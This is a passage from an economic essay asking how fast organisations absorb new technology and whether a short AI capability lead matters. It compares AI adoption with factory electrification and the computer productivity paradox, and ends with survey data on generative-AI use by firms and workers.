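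Another commenter on the review suggested that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research does, which would make ideas easier to hoard than in the past. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough. A different commenter pointed out that turning ideas into abilities takes unusually few resources in software, but that a strategic threat must eventually come from abilities outside software. At that point the AI developer needs factories, armies or customers, and their absorption time limits it too.

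### Fast, but not instant

In Patel's interview, Amodei described one fast exponential in what models can do and another, slightly behind it, in how the economy uses them. He said he saw "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast" both inside Anthropic and among its customers. He rejected both the idea that AI will take forever to spread and the idea that self-improving AI will transform everything at once.

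His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer can set it up easily, but individual developers and young start-ups still adopt such a product many months before a large food company does. The company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and its executives have to understand why it is worth, say, $50 million. They then have to explain it to managers two levels down and roll it out to 3,000 developers. But some large customers wanted the product so much that they were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process.

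Amodei sells AI, so he has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic about it. He pointed to revenue that had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, but revenue measures adoption and use more than absorption. His spending plans are better evidence that he takes delay seriously. He thought a "country of geniuses in a data center" was probably one or two years away, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or five at most. Anthropic has to commit to data centres in advance, and he said that overestimating growth by a year could bankrupt the company. He was therefore buying less computing power than he would if he expected customers to absorb the new models immediately.

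Amodei estimated that coding models gave Anthropic a total speed-up of 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and he expected it to keep growing. Patel asked why, in that case, the leading companies kept changing places every few months. Amodei answered that 5% had been too little to matter and that the advantage was only starting to build up. He added that Anthropic couldn't entirely stop competitors from using its models in their own work, which would help them keep up.

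Legal review, purchasing and persuading distant executives slow an AI developer's sales much more than they slow its use of its own model. If that is right, the developer could get most of the research benefit from a lead of several months before its customers had absorbed much of the new capability. Amodei didn't directly compare absorption at Anthropic with absorption by its customers, but he did apply Amdahl's law to Anthropic's research, which still had steps that AI couldn't do.

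### The questions that divide them

The disagreement depends on a few factual questions. For a firm that buys its AI, the most relevant ones are about past technologies and whether the firm can avoid reorganizing. For an AI developer, much more depends on how quickly it can speed up its own research and how long its rivals stay behind.

| Question | Answer that makes a short lead less important | Answer that makes it more important |
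|---|---|---|
| What delayed the gains from electricity and computers? | Firms had to redesign their work, as they will for AI | Equipment was expensive, slow to install or not yet good enough |
| Do firms absorb AI faster than earlier technologies? | They adopt it faster but change their work as slowly as before | They also change their work faster |
| Can a firm skip the reorganization? | Only for separate tasks that bring modest gains | Yes, with AI workers in existing roles or by starting a new firm |
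| How fast do AI developers absorb their own models? | Computing power and human judgement still hold research back | Each model greatly speeds up work on the next |
| How long do capability leads last? | Rivals catch up before the leader gains much | Leads last long enough to build on, or grow |

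## Why factories took decades to gain from electric motors

Electric motors probably first drove machinery in an American factory in 1883, but the big gain in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. The economist Paul David made this delay famous with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article that compared it with the wait for gains from computers. People who expect firms to absorb AI slowly often cite this history. But for much of the delay, most factories couldn't buy cheap power, so its length doesn't measure how long a factory took to reorganize.

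### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electric motors. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these "line shafts" to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant carrying materials back and forth across the building. The shafts and belts ran all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

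Electricity changed this arrangement in three steps:

1. A large motor replaced the steam engine, and everything else stayed the same. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.
2. In "group drive", each motor turned a short shaft that served one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops, and could run one shop without turning the shafts in the others.
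3. In "unit drive", every machine had its own motor. The shafts disappeared, and managers could arrange the machines in the order in which they worked on the product.

These steps overlapped by decades. Some engineers argued for unit drive in the 1890s, a General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

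Cheaper energy was a small part of the benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost. Higher output mattered far more. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Removing the overhead shafts let factories use travelling cranes and gave them much better light. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

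With unit drive, roofs and walls also no longer had to support heavy shafting, as David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Firms could build lighter, single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. This saved a lot of money, because moving materials accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to an estimate from the 1930s.

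### The surge of the 1920s

The table gives Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The last two columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by about 76% between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few exceptional industries can't explain the surge.

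Total factor productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David estimated in 1990 that growth in electric motor capacity accounted for about half of that acceleration, or roughly 2.5 points. His estimate is a statistical association, and it may credit motors with gains from other changes, because industries that installed more motors may also have been building new plants and changing how they managed people. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, puts the range of published estimates at between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's total factor productivity growth in the 1920s. Some economic historians doubt that electrification had much effect on productivity. *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on electricity and military power, cites Ristuccia and Solomou as sceptics, but also newer research that points to a broad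 gain.

The timing in the table is the best national evidence that having motors wasn't enough to produce large productivity gains. Between 1909 and 1919, motors' share of power rose by 28 percentage points and output per hour rose by 12%. In the next decade, the share rose by 25 points and output per hour by 72%. Devine thinks unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War, although nobody collected comprehensive figures on it. If he is right, many earlier motors were turning shafts in otherwise unchanged factories. The war complicates this because it disrupted investment. David and Wright suggest it may have delayed unit drive and so left more gains for the 1920s.

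### Old factories that still worked

David attributed the slow spread of motors mainly to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). A company planning a new factory could compare the cost of an electric one with that of a steam-powered one, but a company with a working steam-powered factory had already paid for it. The gain from electricity had to cover the whole cost of replacement, so an owner who understood the new layout might still be right to wait.

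Damron's data fit this account. He collected state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. New mills adopted electricity before old ones, and after 1915 the large majority opened with it. Of the 136 that entered after 1919, only 19 didn't use electricity. Three of those were in existing factories that their owners had bought, and five were in towns with no electrified mill. Among the older mills, those that ran on steam were more likely to switch than those on water power, which cost little to run once an owner had built the equipment.

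Raising the money was another problem. In 1915, factories in other North Carolina industries were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity if a corporation owned them than if an individual did. The difference shrank to about three points once Damron accounted for industry and capital invested.

### Power that was expensive or unavailable

In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. For many firms, electrifying meant running a small power station as well as buying motors. Steam turbines and long-distance transmission later made large central stations much cheaper. According to David and Wright, electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when the utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms. By 1919, 57% of factories' motor capacity ran on purchased power.

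Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, make the strongest case that this was the main obstacle. They used census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Within each county, they compared industries that had needed a lot of power in 1890 with those that had needed little. They checked whether the power-intensive industries did better in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheaper. This controls for any advantage a county gave all its industries and any trend that affected an industry everywhere.

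Fiszbein and colleagues found that an industry with high power needs had a productivity gain of about 4% by 1900 and 11% by 1920, compared with one with low needs. When they compared industries without regard to location, the gain appeared only in 1930. The familiar long delay could therefore be an average of places that gained early and places that were still waiting for cheap power. Industries near hydropower also changed how they worked within about ten years, using more capital per worker and a wider range of occupations. They conclude that the main barrier was the price or absence of electricity rather than the need to reorganize.

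That conclusion is a little too strong. The 1900 result relies on a 1912 map of power plants. When the researchers used a list of plants that existed in 1900, their results were much noisier, although they still found gains by 1920. The data are also ten years apart, so a factory that took eight years to reorganize would look fast. And county totals combine old factories with new ones. The study found no significant increase in the number of establishments, but new electric factories could have replaced old ones without changing the total.

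Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a factory needed decades to absorb electricity once it had a cheap supply. Individual cases also suggest faster change. A mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ran successfully on electric motors from 1894, although General Electric had to design motors for the mill that were reportedly at least six times more powerful than any the company had built before.

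### Reorganization and know-how

Damron's study comes closest to measuring what an individual factory gained. Electrified cotton mills were 13% more productive per worker than the others, but better-run mills might have been quicker to electrify. He therefore compared how each mill's productivity changed after it electrified with the change at mills that didn't switch. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. In a smaller set of factories from other industries, output per worker rose by about 25%, with a wide margin of error. These gains are substantial, but the cotton mills' fell well short of the 20–30% that enthusiasts reported in 1901.

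Extra machinery and power explained relatively little of the cotton mills' gain, and Damron infers that most of it came from rearranging production. He also found that mills using only electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with no electricity, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water did hardly better than those without it. This would fit with motors bringing little benefit when added to an old system. But the comparison doesn't follow the same mills over time, and Damron couldn't see how the mills used their motors, so even a fully electric mill might still have had line shafts.

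Some of the necessary changes were beyond any one factory's control. Machine-tool makers had designed their products for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Unit drive also needed much more motor capacity than group drive, often five to seven times as much, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load.

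Expertise was scarce too. David thought that widespread change depended on "building up a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers", who had to work out the details in many kinds of plant. Suppliers could help, as the Detroit Edison Company did in 1905 when it offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. The company stood to sell more electricity to factories that used their motors well.

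### Dearer labour

Factories in the 1920s also had a new reason to save labour. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier. A layout that saved the work of ten labourers was therefore worth 50–70% more to the owner, even if the motors hadn't improved. Employers also raised their hiring standards, and turnover fell. This suited electrified plants, where one careless worker could disrupt all production.

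David and Wright give the rise in wages about as much prominence as electricity, and argue that the two reinforced each other. Wages can't be the whole explanation, because Fiszbein and colleagues find gains well before wages jumped, and wages also rose sharply in Britain, with much less effect.

### What happened in other countries

British manufacturers' labour costs per unit of output, adjusted for prices, rose about as fast as American ones between 1913 and 1924, at roughly 4.5% a year. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the war though far below the American rate of 5.3% in the 1920s.

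The timing in Britain supports the argument about power supply. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright think Britain caught up quickly because a follower can adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

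The smaller British gain is harder to explain. Britain had an overvalued currency and was losing export markets. David and Wright also think American firms had more practice at coping with high wages, and that American high schools produced workers who could more easily learn a succession of new routines. In Germany, motors' share of manufacturing power rose from 20% in 1907 to 76% in 1933, close to the American pace, but *Engines of Power* reports that a productivity gap with the United States remained. Manufacturers in both countries got the technology within years of the Americans but didn't benefit as much from it.

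By 1930 Japanese factories had switched to electricity more completely than American ones, using entirely borrowed technology. Many small workshops had never mechanized with steam, so electric motors were their first powered machinery and they had less to replace. Total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 4.3% a year in the 1920s.

### Did the first to electrify stay ahead?

None of these studies tracks the first factories to electrify to see whether they stayed ahead once their rivals also had motors. Fiszbein and colleagues find that the advantage of industries near hydropower plants lasted until 1940, but electricity was still cheaper near those plants in 1947. Factories there may have stayed ahead because they paid less for power rather than because they electrified first.

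By 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41% in Massachusetts, which had industrialized much earlier. Damron thinks the southern mills benefited from arriving late, because many could build for electricity from the start. He also finds that a mill's productivity before electrification didn't predict when it would electrify.

Ford is the best-known example of a firm that absorbed the new methods early. Its Highland Park plant had a full moving assembly system by the eve of the First World War. Henry Ford later said that electric power had "emancipated industry from the leather belt and line shaft", although Highland Park used a mixture of group and unit drive. As David and Wright report from the historian David Hounshell's work, the company deliberately publicized the reasoning behind its system and the engineering details, and the methods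 spread rapidly in the 1920s.

Even so, Ford made about half of the cars sold in the United States in the early 1920s. General Motors overtook it later in the decade with similar methods and a wider choice of cars. Ford's lead in production methods was therefore worth a great deal for several years, but it wasn't a decisive advantage by the definition used here. Ford's openness helped its competitors, so the case is weak evidence of how long a more secretive firm could have stayed ahead.

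### What an AI adopter shares with an electrifying factory

In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, David warned that the comparison between computers and electricity has many limitations if taken very literally, and the same is true of comparing AI to electricity. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses electrification to show why new technologies need complementary investment, which is a fair lesson to draw from the factories' new layouts. The wait for power lines is less relevant to AI.

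| Cause of delay for factories | Does a firm that buys AI share it? |
|---|---|
| Cheap power had not reached the factory | Mostly not, although high prices or a shortage of computing power could limit use |
| The old plant still worked | Partly: old software and contracts also still work, but a firm can often change them without a new building |
| Machine tools were designed for belts | Partly: much business software assumes a human user |
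| Few people knew how to design an electric factory | Yes, at least at first |
| Labour was cheap until the war | It varies: low wages still weaken the case for change |
| Layouts and jobs had to change | Yes, unless AI can fit into existing jobs |

The insurer with a six-month lead would avoid the slowest parts of electrification, which were waiting for a utility to build a line and for a sound building to wear out. It would still have to redesign its claims process with few experienced people to learn from. The history of electrification gives no reliable figure for how long that takes on its own, because the 40-odd years between the first factory motors and the surge of the 1920s also include delays from all the other causes.

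Better records could separate those causes by showing when each factory gained access to cheap power, when its owner bought motors, when its layout changed and when its output rose. The manuscript returns of the manufacturing census for these years no longer exist, so Damron had to rely on state reports. *The Social Consequences of Technological Change* (Benetti, 2026) uses newly digitized maps of the American high-voltage grid from 1900 to 1940 to study how electrification affected immigrants. The same maps may help researchers date the arrival of power near individual factories.

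If old factories caught up with new ones within a year or two of getting cheap power, electrification would be weak evidence that organizations absorb new technology slowly. If they trailed new factories in the same town by a decade, either old buildings or old habits must have held them back, and the results of owners who rebuilt would show which. A factory that gained slowly even in a new building would be the closest historical parallel to an insurer that has the best AI model but still works in the old way.

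## How long firms took to gain from computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. Computers are in some ways a closer parallel to AI than electric motors are, because a firm could buy them without waiting for a power line or putting up a new building. Economists also have far better records of individual firms for this period. These records suggest the larger gains tended to come two to seven years after a firm invested or reorganized, although none of the main studies measured how long a firm took to go from purchase to full benefit.

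### Flat statistics, then a surge

Solow's remark remained true for almost another decade. Output per hour in American business grew by 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 3.1% between 1950 and 1972, according to figures in David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Total factor productivity barely grew. The slowdown began before most firms had many computers, so the puzzle was mainly why computers had not reversed it.

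Growth in American output per hour then rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–1995 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, according to *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012). In Europe it fell from 2.3% to 1.4%, although European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices.

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. It was about 40 years from the 1950s, when large organizations began using computers, and 14 years from IBM's first personal computer in 1981. Computers also became vastly cheaper and better over that time, so some firms that did little with them in 1970 may have been right to wait for a machine worth reorganizing around. As with electrification, the national delay had too many causes to show how long one firm needed.

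Dedrick, Gurbaxani and Kraemer's *Information Technology and Economic Performance*, a review of more than 50 articles, reports that studies from the 1980s found no connection between computers and American productivity, but that a decade of later research on firms and countries consistently found one.

### Returns that grew over several years

The best-known evidence of delay inside firms comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*. They used data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and asked whether firms that added more computers also increased their output more, after allowing for other inputs. They first compared changes over a single year, then over longer periods.

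Over one year, computers contributed about as much to productivity growth as they would if they earned the same return as any other investment. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. An earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, found, in data on 600 firms, that returns were two to five times as large over seven years as over one.

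Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that a firm gains the full benefit of computers only after it has made other, slower investments in how it works. The pattern fits that explanation, but five to seven years is not a direct measure of absorption time, because the firms kept buying computers throughout the period and some of the machines were nearly new at the end. Errors in the records of what each firm owned could also produce part of the pattern, since they would tend to hide more of the effect over one year than over seven.

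These firms were gaining from computers while the national productivity statistics were still weak. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt point out that the link between computers and productivity appeared in firm data well before national productivity surged. Someone relying on the national figures in 1994 could have concluded that companies had not yet learned to use computers, when some already had.

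### What firms had to change

In a 2002 study of the other investments, Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt asked large firms how they organized work. Three questions were about teamwork, two were about whether workers controlled the pace and methods of their work, and one was about employee involvement. According to the summary in *Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002), firms that combined certain organizational practices with information technology had significantly higher productivity in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

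This mostly compares firms that already worked differently. It is good evidence that computers and certain ways of working go well together, but weaker evidence that a firm would gain by switching, because well-run firms may choose both.

A case in *Beyond Computation* shows why switching to new ways of working is hard. A medical products manufacturer, which the authors call MacroMed, bought flexible computer-controlled machinery to make a wider variety of products. It also abolished piece rates and gave workers more control over scheduling. The results were disappointing at first because workers still followed the old rule of avoiding stopping a machine to change products. That rule had made sense with the old equipment, but it wasted the main advantage of the new machines. The company eventually installed the machinery at a new site with young, hand-picked employees who hadn't learned the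 old habits. This worked so well that managers had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in.

Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson tried to estimate the dollar value of this kind of change. New routines and retrained staff don't appear on a balance sheet, but investors may still pay for them, so the researchers compared firms' stock-market values with the assets on their books. A dollar of ordinary assets should add about a dollar to a firm's market value. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) reports that the figure for a dollar of computers was about $12, with a standard error of about $4.

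The researchers think that a firm with a dollar of computers typically also has around $11 of training, software, processes and other assets that its accounts omit. If a dollar of computers were worth $12 on its own, firms would rush to buy more. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that firms that combined computers with a particular set of organizational practices had disproportionately high market values. The margin of error is wide, though, and the method assumes that investors know what a company's routines are worth. Some of the $11 could reflect good managers, who would have been valuable with or without computers.

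### The same computers under American owners

Bloom and colleagues separated the effects of how a firm is run from those of where it operates by studying establishments in Britain, such as shops, warehouses and factories, from 1995 to 2003. American multinationals owned about 8% of them, other multinationals 31% and purely British firms the rest. All faced the same British laws and could hire from the same workforce.

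In industries that used computers heavily, a 10% increase in computer capital per worker was associated with about 0.5% more output per worker at American-owned establishments and about 0.1% more at other establishments. These estimates come from following the same establishments over time, which removes the effect of any fixed advantage a site has. In other industries, American ownership made no significant difference to the return on computers.

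Bloom and colleagues compared British establishments bought by American companies with others that changed hands. Computers were significantly more productive at the American-bought sites in the second and third years after the takeover, but not in the first. These sites had shown no special advantage beforehand, which suggests that American companies had not simply bought the ones that already used computers best.

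This is probably the most useful evidence on absorption time, because the sites already had computers when the new owners arrived. It suggests that reorganization took two or three years to show results, even when a parent company knew what changes it wanted and had the authority to impose them. But the sample was small, and the first-year estimate is so imprecise that some of the gain may have come sooner. The researchers also followed sites for only three years after a takeover, so they couldn't see whether the gain kept growing.

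They attribute the American advantage to how firms manage people. In 2006 their team interviewed managers at 1,633 firms in seven European countries about hiring, promotion, rewards and how they dealt with poor performers. The interviewers asked open questions and scored the answers without telling the managers. American-owned firms scored higher, and these practices accounted for most of their extra return on computers.

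American banks in the 1980s show why such practices might matter. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers, while personal computers let branch floor staff sell mortgages and insurance, which had largely been the branch manager's job. Head offices could also monitor branches remotely. A bank that couldn't move people into new roles, or remove managers it no longer needed, would have gained much less from the same equipment. An insurer with a new AI model would face many of the same decisions about its claims adjusters.

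Bloom and colleagues calculate that the higher American return on computers could explain about half the gap between American and European productivity growth from 1995 to 2004. The estimate is rough because they apply a result from British establishments to the whole American economy. They also measured management practices only once, so they can't show that firms that changed their practices then gained more from their computers.

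### The productivity J-curve

These studies suggest that much of the cost of a new technology is unrecorded investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson built the productivity J-curve on this idea. While a firm's staff design new routines, its accounts show the same wages and less output. Later the routines help produce more output, but the accounts don't list them as an asset, so the firm appears to produce more from the same inputs.

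For one type of equipment, such as computers, the model's main equation is

true productivity growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (*i* − *k*)

Here *m* is the market value that goes with each dollar of the equipment, including hidden assets, and *s* is spending on the equipment as a share of output. The last bracket compares the growth rate of that spending, *i*, with the growth rate of the accumulated stock, *k*. The total for several types of equipment is the sum of their individual results.

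Suppose each dollar spent on computers comes with $2 of hidden investment, so *m* is 3, and spending on computers is 2% of output. Early on, spending grows by 15% a year and the stock of computers by 8%. True productivity growth is then 2 × 2% × 7% = 0.28 percentage points a year higher than measured growth. Later, spending growth falls to 3% while the stock still grows by 8%, and measured growth is 0.2 points a year too high. When spending and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that this is roughly true of research and development, which also creates hidden assets but has grown steadily for decades.

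The curve is easier to see in a single firm. Suppose a firm produces 100 units of output a year, and labour accounts for 60% of its costs. For two years it takes 5% of its staff off their usual work to build new routines, which cuts output by about 3% and loses the firm about six units in total. The routines then add 1.5 units a year, a quarter of that loss. The example ignores interest and assumes that the routines don't go out of date.

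| Year | Output | Measured productivity (start = 100) | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 | −3 |
| 2 | 97 | 97 | −6 |
| 3 | 101.5 | 101.5 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 101.5 | 101.5 | −3 |
| 5 | 101.5 | 101.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 101.5 | 101.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 101.5 | 101.5 | +1.5 |

The firm breaks even after six years. If it had started six months before an identical rival, it would have been 3% behind when the rival got the technology. Both would then have been in the dip for 18 months. Two years after starting, the early firm would have pulled ahead, producing 4.6% more than its rival for six months until the rival caught up. Overall, the lead would have been worth 0.75 units, or half a year of the eventual gain. A firm that needs to turn such a lead into a lasting advantage has to get through the dip first, and then has only those six months to do it.

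Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figure if the hidden assets that go with computer hardware and software are counted. Software accounts for most of the difference. In workshop slides, Syverson (2022) put the hardware adjustment at 3.7% in 2016 and said that the first half of hardware's J-curve was over.

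The size of the adjustment depends heavily on *m*. If *m* were 12 instead of 3, the errors in the example above would be 5.5 times as large. In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no suitable firm data on hardware and software, so they relied on the earlier stock-market estimate of $12. The hidden assets don't explain why American productivity growth slowed again after 2004, because the statistics had missed many of them before then too.

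The J-curve is also a poor guide to absorption time. A national curve can stay in its early phase for decades because firms keep increasing their spending on software, even if each project pays off within three years. The model also assumes that hidden investments are, on average, worth what they cost. A firm that reorganizes badly has the same dip in productivity without the later rise, so the dip is no evidence that a gain will follow.

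### Other explanations for the paradox

Computers may have been missing from the statistics for a reason besides slow absorption. The economist Daniel Sichel argued in 1997 that they were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. According to David's account of the calculation, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year between 1987 and 1993 and earned about 0.9% of national output, while software grew by about 15% and earned 0.7%. Multiplying each growth rate by its share and adding the results gives a contribution to output growth of only 0.26 percentage points a year.

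David accepted that Sichel might be right but objected that this left the collapse in total factor productivity growth unexplained. Sichel's calculation also assumes that computers earned only a normal return. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found such a return over one year, but a much higher one over seven. Still, Sichel's point seriously weakens the national delay as evidence about firms, because even if every company had absorbed its computers in a month, there may have been too few computers in 1987 for Solow to see much difference.

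Another explanation is that the statistics missed some of what computers produced. A bank customer who can withdraw cash at midnight is better off, but the bank may not record any extra output. Some output was surely missed this way, and David expected new products to make the statistics less reliable. To account for the slowdown, however, the missing output would have had to grow much faster after the early 1970s than before. Missing output also doesn't explain why a firm's measured return on computers would be larger over seven years than over one.

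A third possibility, that only a few industries gained, is partly true. Much of the American productivity surge after 1995 took place in industries that made computers or used them intensively, whereas productivity growth sped up in almost every branch of manufacturing during the electrification boom of the 1920s. But the gains went well beyond computer makers. Productivity growth sped up about as much in Europe's computer and chip industries as in America's, and Europe fell behind mainly in industries that used computers, such as retail and wholesale. In Britain, the American advantage was about as large in other computer-intensive industries as in those two.

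Sichel's argument and the concentration of gains both weaken the case that computers took several decades to pay off. These objections apply less to the firm studies, which suggest a delay of years.

### Did slow absorption protect the leaders?

Rivals also need several years to absorb a new technology, so slow absorption may weaken a leader less than is usually thought, even though it gives rivals time to get the technology too. They may also find the leader's organization much harder to copy than its equipment. MacroMed's competitors could buy similar machines from the same suppliers, but they would still have had to work out which habits to abandon and which jobs to redesign. Ideally they would make these changes all at once, since copying one practice without the others might achieve little.

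In the model behind the J-curve, the faster a firm tries to build up new assets, the more output it has to give up for each one, so it can't match a competitor immediately just by spending more. Bloom and colleagues similarly note that established firms find it difficult to change how they manage people. They cite other researchers' finding that almost all growth in labour productivity in American retail came from better shops replacing worse ones, many of which evidently didn't copy the better ones in time.

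Firms with a lot of intangible computer-related assets tend to be unusually successful. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019) estimates that these assets made up about 25% of firms' total assets by 2016, and that a small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share. This fits the idea that good organization protects a leader's advantage, although firms that were already dominant could also afford to invest more.

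The protection is temporary. Tambe and colleagues find that for most of the period these assets lost value at about the same rate as research and development, and that the rate has been rising as AI spreads. Economists often assume that research and development loses about 15% of its value a year. At that rate, a firm that stopped investing would have less than 40% of its organizational advantage left after six years. Takeovers also show that rivals can import a way of working, since the British establishments began to benefit from American management within two or three years. A rival insurer might get some of the same benefit by hiring managers who had led such a reorganization elsewhere.

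However, this doesn't show that getting a technology first gives a firm a lasting advantage. American multinationals had no earlier access to computers than their European competitors, but they used them better, much as American manufacturers had used machine tools better a century earlier. Slow absorption seems to have protected firms that were good at absorbing technology, whether or not they got it first. The insurer with a six-month lead would benefit from slow absorption only if it was also good at reorganizing, or became good at it through those six months of practice. If a rival were better managed, slow absorption could work against the insurer by giving the rival several years to overtake it.

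To settle this, researchers would need to separate the effect of a head start from the effect of good management. They could do this fairly well if a software supplier installed the same system at competing firms on different dates for reasons unrelated to management quality, such as when its engineers were available. Researchers would score each firm's management before the installation, then record when the firm changed its jobs and processes and how its output and market share developed over the next ten years.

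If firms that got the system six months early were still six months ahead at the end, slow absorption would have neither weakened nor protected their lead. A growing gap would suggest that early practice helps firms improve faster later, while a shrinking gap would suggest that followers learn from the leader's mistakes. If the final ranking matched the firms' management scores and depended little on when they installed the system, a short lead would matter much less than the ability to reorganize.

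## How fast established firms are absorbing generative AI

Researchers can follow generative AI through firms much more closely than they followed computers. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks, and AI developers record how much their customers use it. These sources show that established firms are adopting generative AI quickly and that firms that already have it are using it more. They contain much less evidence that firms are reorganizing around it. At the start of 2026, about nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity.

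### Four measures that people confuse

The share of firms that use AI needs to be distinguished from the share of workers who use it, how much they use it, and its effect on output. An insurer counts as using AI whether one person in marketing asks a chatbot for slogans or AI drafts every claims decision.

The main American source on firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, 17.3% of employers had used AI in some business function in mid-November 2025, and 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau then had to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in its question because of a presidential order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording doesn't seem to have confused businesses, since the figure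 for the two weeks to November 1 was 25.0%.

An earlier change of wording had a much larger effect. Until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the figure jumped to about 18% when the Bureau asked about any business function. Joining the two series in one chart makes this change in the question look like a surge in adoption.

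The figure also depends on whether small firms count as much as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, but that these firms employed 32% of workers, based on a special supplement to the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. By October 2026, about 41% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, according to Willison's averages.

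Other sources give much higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) finds that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its payment data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, who may not be typical of American firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of which used AI. It also notes that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. The think tank EIG (2026) says this is partly because definitions vary and some people use AI inside other software without knowing it.

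The best series on workers' use of AI is the Real-Time Population Survey, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41% of the survey's respondents used generative AI for work in November 2025. The share of workers using AI can exceed the share of firms using it because large firms employ more people and because many workers use AI without any decision by their employer. Bonney and colleagues found staff using AI at firms that hadn't formally adopted it, as well as firms that had adopted it without staff using it in their tasks.

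| Measure | Latest figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American employers using AI in any business function | 25% | October–November 2026 | Census survey |
| American workers using generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 | Real-Time Population Survey |
| Executives' own use of AI | 1.5 hours a week on average | November 2025–January 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Executives reporting no effect on their firm's productivity in the past three years | 89% | November 2025–January 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |

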